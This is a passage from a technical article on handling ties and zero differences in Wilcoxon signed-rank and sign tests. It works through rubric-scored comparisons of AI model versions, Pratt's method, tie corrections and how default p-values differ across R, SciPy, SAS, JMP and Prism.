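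Ties do little to help the signed-rank test because it already gives small differences low ranks. The test loses only a few points of efficiency at a tie rate of 38%. As ties increase further, nearly all the non-zero differences have the same size and share one midrank, so the signed-rank test becomes a sign test. The two columns therefore almost agree at 68% ties and are the same, to two decimals, at 95%.

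The formula for coin tosses also fits Perdikis's results for the EWMA chart. A step of 0.2 corresponds to c = 0.1, where tossing coins reduces the efficiency by 1%. The time to detect a shift rose by the same 1%, from 53.6 to 54.1 samples. The loss is small because the tie rate is low. At 68% ties, the sign test with coin tosses would need more than three times as many pairs as the same test with the zeros dropped.

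All these values are for normally distributed differences, small shifts and large samples. They also assume that the range of differences recorded as zero is centred on zero, which may not be true of a real instrument.

### When the target lies between two marks

Etgar (2024), in *Asymmetry Considerations in Constructing Control Charts*, examined charts of sample averages when the process mean falls between two marks on the scale. In the example, a seed company measures phosphorus in four seeds at a time, using a device that reads only whole micrograms. The mean should be 20.3 micrograms, and the standard deviation is 1.

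Shewhart's limits for this process are 18.8 and 21.8, equally far from the mean. But the average of four whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.25, so the nearest possible averages outside the limits are 18.75 and 22. The first is 1.55 from the mean and the second is 1.7, which makes a false alarm more likely on the low side. Calculated from Etgar's mean, standard deviation and step, the probabilities are about 0.0028 for a low alarm and 0.0011 for a high one. (Etgar prints 0.027 and 0.009, which seem to have the decimal point one place too far to the right.) Together they give a false alarm about every 250 samples instead of every 370.

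Etgar reports that false alarms could occur about every 40 samples in extreme cases, and proposes calculating the probability of each possible average and setting the upper and lower limits separately. Etgar also quotes a rule of thumb from the engineer Ilya Gertsbakh that an instrument can be treated as exact if the standard deviation is more than twice the step. Scores from 1 to 5 cannot meet this rule, because their standard deviation is at most 2 levels, a maximum reached only when half the scores are 1 and half are 5.

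Etgar's kind of asymmetry comes from comparing readings with a fixed target, so it does not arise in a paired comparison of two versions. If the versions are exchangeable and the grader uses the same rubric for both, a difference of +1 is exactly as likely as −1, wherever the boundaries between levels lie. Asymmetry would be a serious problem if a developer instead tested one version's scores against a fixed pass mark, such as an average of 3.5, because the signed-rank test's null hypothesis requires symmetric differences. *Exploring the Robustness of Wilcoxon Signed Rank-based Control Charts* (2024) warns that charts based on the test can perform badly when engineers wrongly assume symmetry.

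### How far a grader resembles an instrument

The rounding model describes an instrument that compares a single reading with a target. A grader instead scores two answers separately, and the analyst then subtracts one score from the other, which changes how rounding affects small differences.

Suppose answer quality is continuous, each rubric level covers a stretch of the same length (one step), and the new version is better by 0.2 steps on every prompt. An instrument that measured the difference directly and rounded it to a whole step would record zero every time. A grader that rounds each answer separately will sometimes record a gain. If the old answer lies in the top 20% of its level, the new one crosses into the next level and the difference is +1. Otherwise, the pair ties.

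If the old answers are spread evenly within their levels, a true gain of 0.2 steps on every prompt leaves 80% of pairs tied and 20% differing by +1. The average recorded difference is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which equals the true gain. Similarly, a true gain of 1.3 steps appears as +1 on 70% of prompts and +2 on the other 30%, which averages 1.3. A real improvement can therefore be measurable even when many pairs tie. In the idealised case of the 0.2-step gain, every non-zero difference is positive, so a two-sided test needs six of them to reach the 5% level, which takes about 30 prompts on average.

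Real gains vary from prompt to prompt, and rounding each answer's score separately then makes the sign test less efficient than the formula for a zone centred on zero gives. A true difference of 0.1 steps can be recorded as +1 if a boundary between levels lies between the two answers, while a difference of 0.9 steps can be recorded as a tie. If the true differences are normally distributed and the old version's answers are spread evenly within their levels, the sign test's efficiency peaks at 0.74, when about 31% of pairs tie. When 80% of pairs tie, it is 0.31, half of the 0.62 for a zone centred on zero.

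The average gain is preserved only if answers are spread evenly within levels, and they may instead cluster at certain points. If every old answer were in the middle of its level, the grader would never record a gain of 0.2 steps. If every old answer were just below a boundary, the grader would always record that gain as a full level.

A rubric also has a highest and a lowest level, whereas most gauges are normally used away from their limits. If 80% of the old answers are already at the top level, an improvement cannot raise the scores on those prompts. If the other 20% are spread evenly within their levels, a true gain of 0.2 steps on every prompt appears as an average gain of 0.04 steps.

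The grader's levels may also differ in width, unlike the millimetres on a gauge. If level 3 covers twice as much of the quality scale as the other levels, a gain of 0.2 lifts an answer from level 3 to level 4 only if the answer started in the top tenth of level 3. The average recorded gain for answers that start at level 3 is then 0.1. The signed-rank test also gives a rise from 1 to 2 the same rank as a rise from 3 to 4, even if one is a much bigger improvement.

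Castagliola and colleagues first describe an instrument that has bias and random error as well as rounding, but then leave out the first two to study rounding alone. That is reasonable for a well-calibrated gauge, but AI graders often give the same answer a different score when they grade it again.

Some noise before rounding can bring an answer's average score closer to its true quality. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 3.0 and 3.2. A noiseless grader gives both a 3 every time. If random error with a standard deviation of half a step affects each score before rounding, the average scores over many gradings are 3.00 and almost exactly 3.20, because the better answer gets a 4 more often and a 2 less often. However, noise makes individual differences less reliable. When a noiseless grader with equally spaced levels gives a tie, the two answers must be less than one step apart, but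 noise removes that firm limit.

Bias can cancel out in a paired comparison. If a grader scores every answer half a step too high, subtracting one version's score from the other's removes most of the error, except near the ends of the scale. But some AI graders favour answers with headings and bullet points, and if the new version uses more of them, this bias raises its scores more than the old version's. The equivalent error in a gauge would be reading too long for parts from one machine but not for parts from another.

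## Which rule for ties is used, and how much does it change the result?

The rule for zeros can decide whether a comparison is significant. Suppose both versions answer 200 prompts and a grader scores every answer on a five-level rubric, with these invented results:

| Size of the paired difference | Prompts | New version higher | New version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | – | – |
| 1 level | 40 | 21 | 19 |
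| 2 levels | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Three-quarters of the pairs tie, which is within the range that studies of AI graders report. The one-level changes split almost evenly, while nine of the ten two-level changes favour the new version.

Dropping the zeros gives a p-value of 0.037. John Pratt's *Remarks on Zeros and Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Procedures* (1959) proposed counting the zeros when ranking, which gives 0.125. Both tests are valid under exchangeability. The p-values differ because dropping zeros gives a two-level change much more weight than a one-level change, while Pratt's method gives it only slightly more.

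### Midranks and the tie correction

Whatever an analyst does with the zeros, the 50 non-zero differences still need ranks. The 40 one-level changes would occupy ranks 1 to 40. The usual solution is to give each one the midrank, which is the average of the ranks that the tied group would occupy:

One-level changes: (1 + 40)/2 = 20.5

Two-level changes: (41 + 50)/2 = 45.5

Gains and losses of the same size cancel, so only the surplus of gains counts towards T:

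T = (21 − 19) × 20.5 + (9 − 1) × 45.5 = 41 + 364 = 405

Each difference still contributes plus or minus its rank with equal chance, so the variance of T is still the sum of the squared ranks. The manual page for Stata's *signrank*, a command in a statistics package, gives this sum as the exact variance with or without ties. Here it is:

Variance of T = 40 × 20.5² + 10 × 45.5² = 37,512.5

The formula for untied ranks, n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, would give 42,925. It is too large because replacing different ranks with their average always lowers the sum of their squares. Ranks 3 and 4, for example, have squares that add up to 25, but two midranks of 3.5 have squares that add up to 24.5. In general, a group of t tied sizes lowers the variance by the sum of the squared distances of t consecutive ranks from their average, which is (t³ − t)/12. This reduction is the tie correction:

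One-level changes: (40³ − 40)/12 = 5,330

Two-level changes: (10³ − 10)/12 = 82.5

Corrected variance: 42,925 − 5,330 − 82.5 = 37,512.5

Some formulas, including the one in the code of R Project's *compare test stats* (2025), divide by 48 instead of 12 because they apply to the sum of the positive ranks, which has a quarter of T's variance.

The standard deviation of T is the square root of 37,512.5, or 193.7. T is 405/193.7 = 2.09 standard deviations from zero, and the normal curve gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037. Without the tie correction, the standard deviation would be 207.2, T would be 1.95 standard deviations from zero, and the p-value would be 0.051.

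The correction is largest when all the differences have the same size. The formula for untied ranks then overstates the variance by up to a third, which makes z as much as 13% too low. Leaving the correction out makes the test too cautious. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a user study of a system that turns clinicians' questions into database queries, assigns midranks but gives the standard deviation for untied ranks. If the study calculated its p-values that way, any ties in the sizes of the differences made them too large.

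The error from using the distribution for untied ranks on tied data is often small. Course notes from the University of Minnesota include an example with 12 differences where that distribution gives a one-sided p-value of 0.039 and the exact value is 0.033.

An analyst could also break the ties at random by shuffling ranks 1 to 40 among the one-level changes and ranks 41 to 50 among the two-level changes. The untied variance would then be correct, but the result would depend on the shuffle. In the example, about half of all shuffles would give a p-value below 0.05.

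Conservative tie-breaking removes the randomness by ranking the losses above the gains within each tied group. The 21 one-level gains would get ranks 1 to 21, the 19 one-level losses ranks 22 to 40, and the single two-level loss rank 50, so T would fall from 405 to −3. This rule is reasonable for a sample with one or two ties, but on rubric scores it can remove all evidence of a difference between the versions.

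Midranks have their own flaw, which is that the p-value can rise when the new version does better. Pratt illustrated this with the differences 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4. The four tied values get rank 2.5, and the others get 5, 6 and −7. Of the 128 patterns of signs, 14 have negative ranks that add up to 7 or less in size, so the one-sided p-value is 0.109. If three of the 1s rise to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the ranks become 1 to 6 and −7. Now 19 patterns have negative ranks that add up to 7 or less, and the p-value rises to 0.148. A grader that uses whole levels cannot record such small rises.

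### The case for dropping zeros

Wilcoxon's 1945 paper did not cover zero differences. Wilcoxon later advised removing them and ranking the rest, and the calculation above followed that advice. Leuchs and Neuhäuser, in *A SAS/IML algorithm for exact nonparametric paired tests*, note that most applications do the same.

Recent studies of language models often drop zeros too. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) altered papers, reviews and rebuttals to see how the scores changed, and discarded every case where the score stayed the same. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) excluded zeros when it compared language models in pairs.

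The sign-flip argument supports this rule. Swapping the version labels leaves a zero at zero, so a zero adds nothing to T or its variance. The sign test ignores zeros for the same reason. Stata's manual notes that every sign-flipped version of the data has the same number of zeros as the original, so the number of positive signs has the same distribution as the number of heads when a fair coin is tossed once for each non-zero difference.

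The University of Minnesota notes accept dropping ties in the signed-rank test, but say that ignoring data that favour the null hypothesis "still seems like cheating". Two exchangeable versions could tie on every prompt or on none, so a large number of ties is not evidence that they are exchangeable. The objection would be right if the question were how large the change is, because 150 ties are good evidence that the grader's scores did not change on most prompts.

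The paired t-test gives nearly the same result with or without the zeros. On all 200 prompts, its steps are:

Sum of the differences = (21 − 19) × 1 + (9 − 1) × 2 = 18

Mean difference = 18/200 = 0.09

Sum of the squared differences = 40 × 1² + 10 × 2² = 80

Variance of the differences = (80 − 200 × 0.09²)/199 = 0.394

Standard error = √(0.394/200) = 0.0444

t = 0.09/0.0444 = 2.03

With 199 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.044. Repeating the test on only the 50 nonzero differences gives t = 2.08 and a p-value of 0.043. Zeros don't change the sum of the differences (18) or the sum of their squares (80), so t stays close to 18/√80 = 2.01 however many zeros there are.

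### Pratt's method and Cureton's variance

Pratt's method ranks all 200 differences by size and then leaves the zeros out of the sum. The zeros are the smallest, so they occupy ranks 1 to 150 and push every other rank up by 150:

One-level changes: ranks 151 to 190, midrank 170.5

Two-level changes: ranks 191 to 200, midrank 195.5

T = 2 × 170.5 + 8 × 195.5 = 341 + 1,564 = 1,905

Edward Cureton worked out the variance for this method in 1967. His formula starts with the untied variance for all n differences and subtracts the part that belongs to the n₀ zeros, whose ranks never enter T. It then subtracts the tie correction for the non-zero differences:

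Variance of T = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 − n₀(n₀ + 1)(2n₀ + 1)/6 − the sum of (t³ − t)/12

Variance of T = 2,686,700 − 1,136,275 − 5,412.5 = 1,545,012.5

The zeros need no tie correction because the second term already removes their whole contribution. Adding the squared midranks directly, 40 × 170.5² + 10 × 195.5², gives the same total. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) gives Cureton's formula for the sum of the positive ranks as part of a method for testing whether one speech-recognition system is fairer than another.

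The standard deviation is 1,243, so z = 1,905/1,243 = 1.53 and the p-value is 0.125. Counting the sign patterns exactly gives p-values of 0.035 for dropping zeros and 0.121 for Pratt's method, so the normal approximation does not cause the gap between the two rules.

Leuchs and Neuhäuser write that Pratt's method has the same variance as Wilcoxon's test, but Cureton's formula gives a different variance. This does not affect their p-values, because their program counts sign patterns and does not use the variance.

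### How much more does a two-level change count?

When the analyst drops the zeros, a two-level change gets 2.22 times the rank of a one-level change (45.5/20.5). Under Pratt's method, the ratio is only 1.15 (195.5/170.5), because both ranks are higher by 150.

Only this ratio affects z, because multiplying every rank by the same number changes T and its standard deviation equally. If a two-level change counts r times as much as a one-level change, then for the 200 prompts:

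z = (2 + 8r)/√(40 + 10r²)

This formula covers several analyses of the same scores:

| Analysis | r | z | p-value from the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 1 | 1.41 | 0.157 |
| Pratt's method | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.125 |
| Sum of the actual differences | 2 | 2.01 | 0.044 |
| Dropping zeros | 2.22 | 2.09 | 0.037 |

The sign test counts 30 gains among 50 changes, and its exact two-sided p-value is 0.20, higher than the one in the table. This is twice the chance of 30 or more heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.101. The normal curve gives 0.157 because it leaves out about half of the probability of exactly 30 heads.

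The ratio also shows why Pratt's method approaches the sign test as the number of zeros grows. The next table keeps the 50 non-zero differences and changes only the number of prompts on which the versions tie:

| Zeros | Tie rate | r under Pratt's method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.22 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.82 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.35 | 0.093 |
| 150 | 75% | 1.15 | 0.125 |
| 450 | 90% | 1.05 | 0.145 |
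| 950 | 95% | 1.03 | 0.151 |

With Pratt's method, ten zeros are enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. A developer could therefore lose a significant result by adding easy prompts that both versions always answer perfectly, even though those prompts do not show which version is better. Dropping the zeros gives a p-value of 0.037 in every row.

Pratt's method does not always give the higher p-value, although the documentation for SciPy's *wilcoxon*, a function in a Python library, labels it "more conservative". Suppose the new version had gained one level on 28 prompts and lost one level on 12, while the two-level changes split five to five. The two-level changes would cancel in T but still add to its variance, so giving them more weight would weaken the result:

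Dropping zeros: T = 16 × 20.5 = 328, z = 1.69, p = 0.090

Pratt's method: T = 16 × 170.5 = 2,728, z = 2.19, p = 0.028

Here the improvement is significant under Pratt's method but not when zeros are dropped. Compared with dropping zeros, Pratt's method generally favours a version whose advantage comes from many small changes rather than from large ones.

With a pass/fail grader, the two rules give the same result. Every non-zero difference has the same size, so all n of them share one midrank, w, under either rule. If there are u gains and d losses, T is (u − d)w and its variance is nw². The midrank cancels, leaving z = (u − d)/√n, which is the z statistic for the sign test.

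### Samples with few zeros

The choice of rule matters less when few pairs tie. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compares two settings of a decision-tree learning program on 14 data sets, two of which show no difference in performance. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.011 whether the analyst drops the two zero differences or uses Pratt's method.

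In a medical example, Leuchs and Neuhäuser analysed white blood cell counts from ten patients before and after an antibiotic, and both rules gave the same exact two-sided p-value of 6/256, or 0.023. Two patients' counts did not change. Of the other eight, only one rose, and its change was the second smallest in size. Under either rule, only three patterns of rises and falls are at least as favourable to the drug as the observed one: the observed pattern itself, the one with no rises, and the one in which only the smallest change is a rise.

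Even a few zeros can matter when the p-value is close to 0.05. SAS's *Modifications of the Wilcoxon signed rank test and exact p-values* (2023) includes an example with 30 pairs, four of which have a difference of zero. With the normal approximation, the p-value is 0.045 after dropping the zeros and 0.051 with Pratt's method.

### Splitting the zeros between the two sides

Demšar follows a different rule, which gives half of the zeros' ranks to the sum for gains and half to the sum for losses. In the 200-prompt example, the zeros' ranks add up to 11,325, so each side receives 5,662.5:

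Sum for gains = 21 × 170.5 + 9 × 195.5 + 5,662.5 = 11,002.5

Sum for losses = 19 × 170.5 + 1 × 195.5 + 5,662.5 = 9,097.5

These sums differ by 1,905, the same T as in Pratt's method, because the two halves cancel. But Demšar's formula uses the variance for 200 untied differences, which is 2,686,700. This gives a standard deviation of 1,639, so z falls to 1.16 and the p-value rises to 0.245.

That variance is too large because it assumes each zero's rank could fall entirely on one side or the other. Half of the rank always goes to each side, so the zeros add no variance. Pratt's method uses the correct sign-flip variance, and with it the split also gives 0.125. With this many zeros, Demšar's formula would lower a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 1%.

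The error is negligible in Demšar's example, where only two of the 14 differences are zero and the formula still gives a p-value of 0.011. It becomes serious when most rubric scores tie.

Statisticians had already disagreed about a similar proposal for the sign test. Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, noted some uncertainty about how to treat zeros and cited a 1946 proposal by Dixon and Mood to count half of them as positive. In the example, that would add 75 to the 30 real gains, making 105 positives out of 200. Treating these as 200 coin tosses would give a p-value of about 0.52 instead of 0.20. This calculation treats the 75 added gains as though they could have come out differently, although they are fixed.

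### Giving the zeros random signs

An analyst can assign each zero a sign by tossing a coin. All 200 differences then have a sign, and the 150 zeros share the midrank 75.5. The zeros add 150 × 75.5² to the variance, bringing the total to 2,400,050 and the standard deviation to 1,549.

This test is valid, but its result depends heavily on the coin flips. T is 1,905 + 75.5 × (heads − tails), and the random term has a standard deviation of 925. If many analysts tested the same scores this way, their average z would be 1.23, and 90% of them would get a z between about 0.25 and 2.21 (p-values from 0.80 down to 0.03). About one in nine would report a significant improvement.

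Putter proved in 1955 that giving ties random signs reduces the power and large-sample efficiency of the one-sided sign test, compared with a test that does not randomise. Castagliola and colleagues recommended coin tosses for control charts that needed a fixed alarm limit. Comparing two model versions doesn't require such a limit, and when three-quarters of the pairs tie, the noise from the tosses can obscure the real differences.

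### Pratt's argument against dropping zeros

Pratt showed that dropping zeros can make a sample look better after every value in it gets worse. The example has 13 differences:

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

If the analyst drops the zero, the 11 positive differences get ranks 1 to 11 and the negative one gets rank 12. The one-sided p-value is the share of sign patterns whose negative ranks add up to 12 or less. There are 70 such patterns out of 2¹² = 4,096, so the p-value is 0.0171. (Leuchs and Neuhäuser, who repeat the example, print 60 as the numerator, but their decimal value matches 70.)

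If every difference is lowered by 0.5, the zero becomes −0.5 and gets rank 1, the positive differences move up to ranks 2 to 12, and −18.5 gets rank 13. The negative ranks add up to 14. Of the 2¹³ = 8,192 sign patterns, 109 have negative ranks that add up to 14 or less, so the p-value is 0.0133. The new version now does worse on every prompt than it did in the original data, but the evidence that it is better is stronger. At a significance threshold of 0.015, only the worse results would be significant.

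The reversal happens because the former zero is now a loss with the lowest possible rank. It raises the ranks of 11 gains but only one other loss, so T rises from 54 to 63.

Pratt's method avoids this because the zero already has rank 1 before the values fall. The positive differences have ranks 2 to 12 from the start, and the negative one has rank 13. Of the 4,096 patterns, 49 have negative ranks that add up to 13 or less, so the p-value is 0.0120. After the values fall, the p-value is again 0.0133, so it rises as it should. Leuchs and Neuhäuser therefore recommend Pratt's method whenever zeros are possible.

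The reversal can also happen on a rubric. Suppose the new version gains two levels on 11 prompts, loses four levels on one and scores the same on the rest. With those zero differences dropped, z is 2.32. If one of them becomes a one-level loss, z rises to 2.37.

This is more likely when one-level changes are rare. The new loss then gets a low rank and subtracts little from T, while the larger changes all move up one rank, which raises T if more of them are gains than losses. In the 200-prompt example, which has 40 one-level changes, an added loss weakens the evidence, as it should. Turning one of the 150 ties into a one-level loss makes it the 41st one-level change, so the midranks become 21 and 46.5. T falls from 405 to 393, and the p-value rises from 0.037 to 0.049.

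### Conover's reply

In *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973), William Conover compared how many pairs each rule needs to detect a real difference in large samples, and found that neither rule was always better. Pratt's method needed fewer pairs in an example with a discrete uniform distribution, where every possible difference is equally likely under the null hypothesis, while dropping zeros needed fewer in an example with a binomial distribution, which has most of its values near the centre.

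For example, suppose the score differences can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and a slight improvement makes two-level changes favour the new version twice as strongly as one-level changes do. The most efficient test then gives a two-level change twice the weight of a one-level change.

In the uniform case, each of the five differences has probability 1/5. Under Pratt's method, the zeros fill the lowest fifth of the ranks, the one-level changes fill the next two-fifths, and the two-level changes fill the rest. The midranks of the one-level and two-level changes are then 0.4 and 0.8 of the way up the list, which gives the ideal ratio of 2. Dropping the zeros moves these midranks to 0.25 and 0.75, for a ratio of 3 and an efficiency of 98%.

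In the binomial case, score differences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Dropping the zeros gives a two-level change 2.25 times the average rank of a one-level change, with an efficiency of 99.7%. Pratt's method, which includes the zeros in the ranking, lowers that ratio to 1.5 and the efficiency to 98%.

The differences in efficiency are small in both cases because at most 38% of the pairs tie. The 200-prompt example has more ties, so the choice of rule matters more there. If the two-level changes lean towards the new version twice as strongly as the one-level changes, dropping zeros has an efficiency of 99.7% and Pratt's method 93%. If changes of both sizes lean equally, dropping zeros has an efficiency of 87% and Pratt's method 99.7%.

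Under both rules, the weight of a two-level change relative to a one-level change depends on how many changes there are of each size. Under Pratt's method it also depends on the number of zeros, so the analyst can't choose it directly with either rule. If the example had 10 one-level changes and 40 two-level changes, dropping the zeros would give midranks of 5.5 and 30.5, and a two-level change would count about 5.5 times as much as a one-level change.

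An analyst has a reason to drop the zeros if they expect the improvement to appear mainly in large changes, and a reason to use Pratt's method if they expect improvements to be as common among small changes as among large ones. They have to choose before seeing the scores, because running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the Type I error rate above 5%.

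## Why can two programs give different p-values for the same scores?

Statistics programs differ in how they handle zero differences and calculate the p-value by default. For the 200 prompts of which 150 tied, common programs give two-sided p-values between 0.035 and 0.126. Updating a program can also change the result. The current version of R gives 0.037, and the next version will give 0.126 for the same command.

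### Counting sign patterns when ranks are tied

To calculate an exact p-value with ties, a program keeps the midranks fixed and counts the sign patterns at least as extreme as the observed one. For Pratt's sample of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4, these are the patterns whose negative midranks add up to 7 or less.

There are more than a quadrillion patterns for 50 differences, too many to list, so programs build up the counts one rank at a time. *Wilcoxon's Signed Ranks Test*, a manual page for the statistics program StatsDirect, includes code that first doubles the ranks so that midranks become whole numbers. The ranks in Pratt's sample then become 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 12 and 14, and the limit of 7 becomes 14.

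Let c(s) be the number of patterns whose doubled negative ranks add up to s. Before any rank enters, c(0) = 1 and all other counts are zero. Each doubled rank v then changes the counts as follows:

New c(s) = old c(s) + old c(s − v)

The first term covers patterns in which the new rank is positive and leaves the sum alone. The second covers patterns in which it is negative and adds v. For Pratt's sample, the counts up to the limit are:

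| Rank added (doubled) | c(0) | c(5) | c(10) | c(12) | c(14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The last row adds up to 14, so the p-value is 14/128, or 0.109. With 50 differences, the doubled sum cannot exceed 2,550, and the calculation takes about 128,000 additions.

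Rubric scores make the exact distribution easier to compute, because only the number of positive differences in each group of tied sizes matters. That number follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in coin tosses. In the 200-prompt example, the 40 one-level changes can include 0 to 40 gains and the 10 two-level changes can include 0 to 10, so there are only 41 × 11 = 451 combinations. SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure* describes its exact distribution as a combination of scaled binomial distributions.

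### Why printed tables fail

A printed table for seven differences is based on the ranks 1 to 7. For a negative sum of 7, it gives 19/128, or 0.148. Breaking the ties also gives 0.148, whatever order the analyst picks, because all four tied values are positive and −4 always has rank 7.

In the five extra patterns, the negative ranks are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 5} and {1, 6}. Their sums are 6 or 7, within the limit. With midranks, the same patterns have sums of 7.5 or 8.5, just over it. So the midrank p-value is not an average of the p-values from different ways of breaking the ties.

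A complete set of tables would need a separate distribution for every way the sizes of the differences can tie. For n differences there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is 64 for seven differences and 524,288 for twenty. Pratt's method would also need a separate set of tables for each number of zeros.

### The normal approximation and its corrections

For larger samples, most programs divide T by its standard deviation and take the p-value from the normal curve. The curve is continuous, but a sum of untied ranks is always a whole number, so a positive sum of 21 represents the interval from 20.5 to 21.5. The continuity correction therefore moves the positive sum half a unit towards its mean before the division. T changes by two when the positive sum changes by one, so the correction to T is one unit.

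In Pratt's sample, T is 14 and its variance is 135. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.114 without the continuity correction and 0.132 with it. The exact value is 0.109, so the correction makes the approximation less accurate here.

The usual continuity correction of half a unit suits a rank sum that moves in steps of one, but tied ranks can make the steps much larger. If a pass/fail grader recorded 30 gains and 20 losses, every change would have the midrank 25.5, so the sum of the positive ranks would move in steps of 25.5. The usual correction would raise the two-sided p-value only from 0.157 to 0.159, while a correction of half the actual step, 12.75, would raise it to 0.203, which matches the p-value from the exact test.

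In the 200-prompt example with zeros dropped, the continuity correction raises the p-value only from 0.0365 to 0.0370. Leaving out the tie correction raises it more, to 0.051, which is further from the exact value of 0.035.

The approximation can also be far off when nearly all differences have the same sign. A check log from CRAN (2025), the archive of R packages, shows old and new R output for eleven differences that are all positive. The old version used the normal curve with a continuity correction and gave a p-value of 0.00384. The new version counts sign patterns and gives 2/2,048, or 0.00098, about a quarter of the old value.

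SAS uses Student's t distribution instead of the normal curve, which amounts to a one-sample t-test on the signed ranks. On the 200 prompts, t is 2.17 with 49 degrees of freedom and the p-value is 0.035. Programs can therefore disagree even on data without ties. PSI AIMS's *Wilcoxon signed-rank test in R, SAS and StatXact* compared the programs on 240 untied pairs from an asthma trial. The p-values from R and StatXact matched, but the one from SAS differed.

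### What each program does by default

The defaults below come from R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, JMP's *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2021), GraphPad's *Interpreting the P value* (for the program Prism), and the manuals of SciPy, SAS and StatsDirect. The last column shows the result of applying each set of rules to the 200 prompts.

| Program | Zeros | When it counts exactly | Otherwise | p-value |
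|---|---|---|---|---|
| R 4.6, *wilcox.test* | Pratt's method if exact, dropped if not | Fewer than 50 values | Normal, continuity correction | 0.037 |
| R 4.7, in development | Pratt's method | Fewer than 50 values | Normal, continuity correction | 0.126 |
| coin, an R package | Pratt's method | On request | Normal | 0.125 |
| SciPy, *wilcoxon* | Dropped | Up to 50 values, or 13 if any are tied or zero | Normal | 0.037 |
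| SAS, PROC UNIVARIATE | Dropped | Up to 20 non-zero differences | Student's t | 0.035 |
| JMP 16 | Pratt's method | Up to 20 pairs | Student's t | 0.126 |
| Prism 11 | Analyst chooses | Fewer than 200 pairs | Normal | 0.035–0.037 or 0.121–0.126 |
| StatsDirect | Dropped | Up to 200 non-zero differences | Normal | 0.035 |

Prism has a range for each rule because GraphPad says which method Prism uses for fewer than 200 pairs and for more than 200, but not for exactly 200.

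Almost all of the difference between the programs' p-values comes from how they handle zeros. SAS and JMP come from the same corporate group and both use Student's t here, but their p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05. PROC UNIVARIATE has no option for Pratt's method. SAS refers users who want it to the macro by Leuchs and Neuhäuser, which also computes exact p-values for samples of any size and ran quickly on 200 observations.

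In R, coin's *wilcoxsign_test* can either drop the zeros or use Pratt's method. Rupert (2011), in *The three routines in R that calculate the wilcoxon signed-rank test give different p-values*, asked other R users which routine was correct, using eleven pairs from Pratt's paper. Two of the pairs have a difference of zero, and the other nine differences all have different sizes. Exact counting gives a p-value of 0.055 if the analyst drops the zeros and 0.090 under Pratt's method, and each value is correct for its rule. After dropping the zeros, the normal curve gives 0.051 without a continuity correction and 0.058 with one.

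SciPy's option *method='exact'* uses the distribution for untied ranks even when the data contain ties, which is the same mistake as leaving out the tie correction. The manual warns that the result is then not exact. On Pratt's seven values, the default setting tries every sign pattern and gives 0.109, while "exact" gives 0.148. If an analyst passes the 50 non-zero differences from the 200 prompts to SciPy and chooses "exact", the p-value rises from 0.037 to about 0.051.

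For larger tied samples, SciPy can flip signs at random many times instead of trying every pattern. With 10,000 random patterns, the p-value for the 200 prompts would typically differ from 0.035 by 0.002 or 0.003, and it would change from run to run unless the analyst fixed the random seed.

### The change in R

Before version 4.6.0, R could not calculate an exact p-value for data with ties or zeros. Even if the user asked for an exact result, it dropped the zeros, used the normal curve and printed a warning. Viechtbauer (2021), in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*, showed this with a five-value sample. R Project's *NEWS for R version 4.6.1* (2026) lists exact calculation with ties among the new features of 4.6.0. The warning is gone, and R now drops zeros only when it uses the normal curve.

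The StatsDirect example of aggression scores for twelve pairs of twins shows the effect. One pair has equal scores, so its difference is zero. Older versions of R gave a positive rank sum of 41.5 and a p-value of 0.4765. R 4.6 gives 48.5 and 0.458 because the zero now gets rank 1, which raises the rank of each of the seven positive differences by one. If the user removes the zero first, R 4.6 gives a rank sum of 41.5 again and the exact p-value, 0.4756.

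Under the split rule in R 4.6, adding a tied prompt to an evaluation of about 50 prompts can lower the p-value, even though a tie favours neither version. Suppose a new version ties with the old one on 30 of 49 prompts, gains one level on seven, loses one level on six and gains two levels on six. With fewer than 50 values, R calculates an exact p-value with Pratt's method and gets 0.069. If the developer adds one more prompt and the versions tie on it, R switches to the normal curve and drops the zeros, and the p-value falls to 0.028.

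According to the R Project's development manual, R removes this jump from version 4.7.0 by applying Pratt's method to the normal approximation, but old analyses of large samples will no longer reproduce under the default settings. Developers can keep the earlier rule by deleting zero differences before calling the function.

Other programs have changed too. SciPy 1.7 computed exact p-values only for samples of up to 25 observations without ties. Prism always dropped zeros until version 6 let users choose. According to GraphPad, when a sample had ties and fewer than 15 pairs, Prism 3 and 4 used the distribution for untied data but labelled the result an approximation. DiscreteTests' *NEWS* (2026) describes a bug in an R package that produced wrong standard deviations under Pratt's method, some of them negative. The developers fixed it in September 2026.

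### Ties that the computer misses

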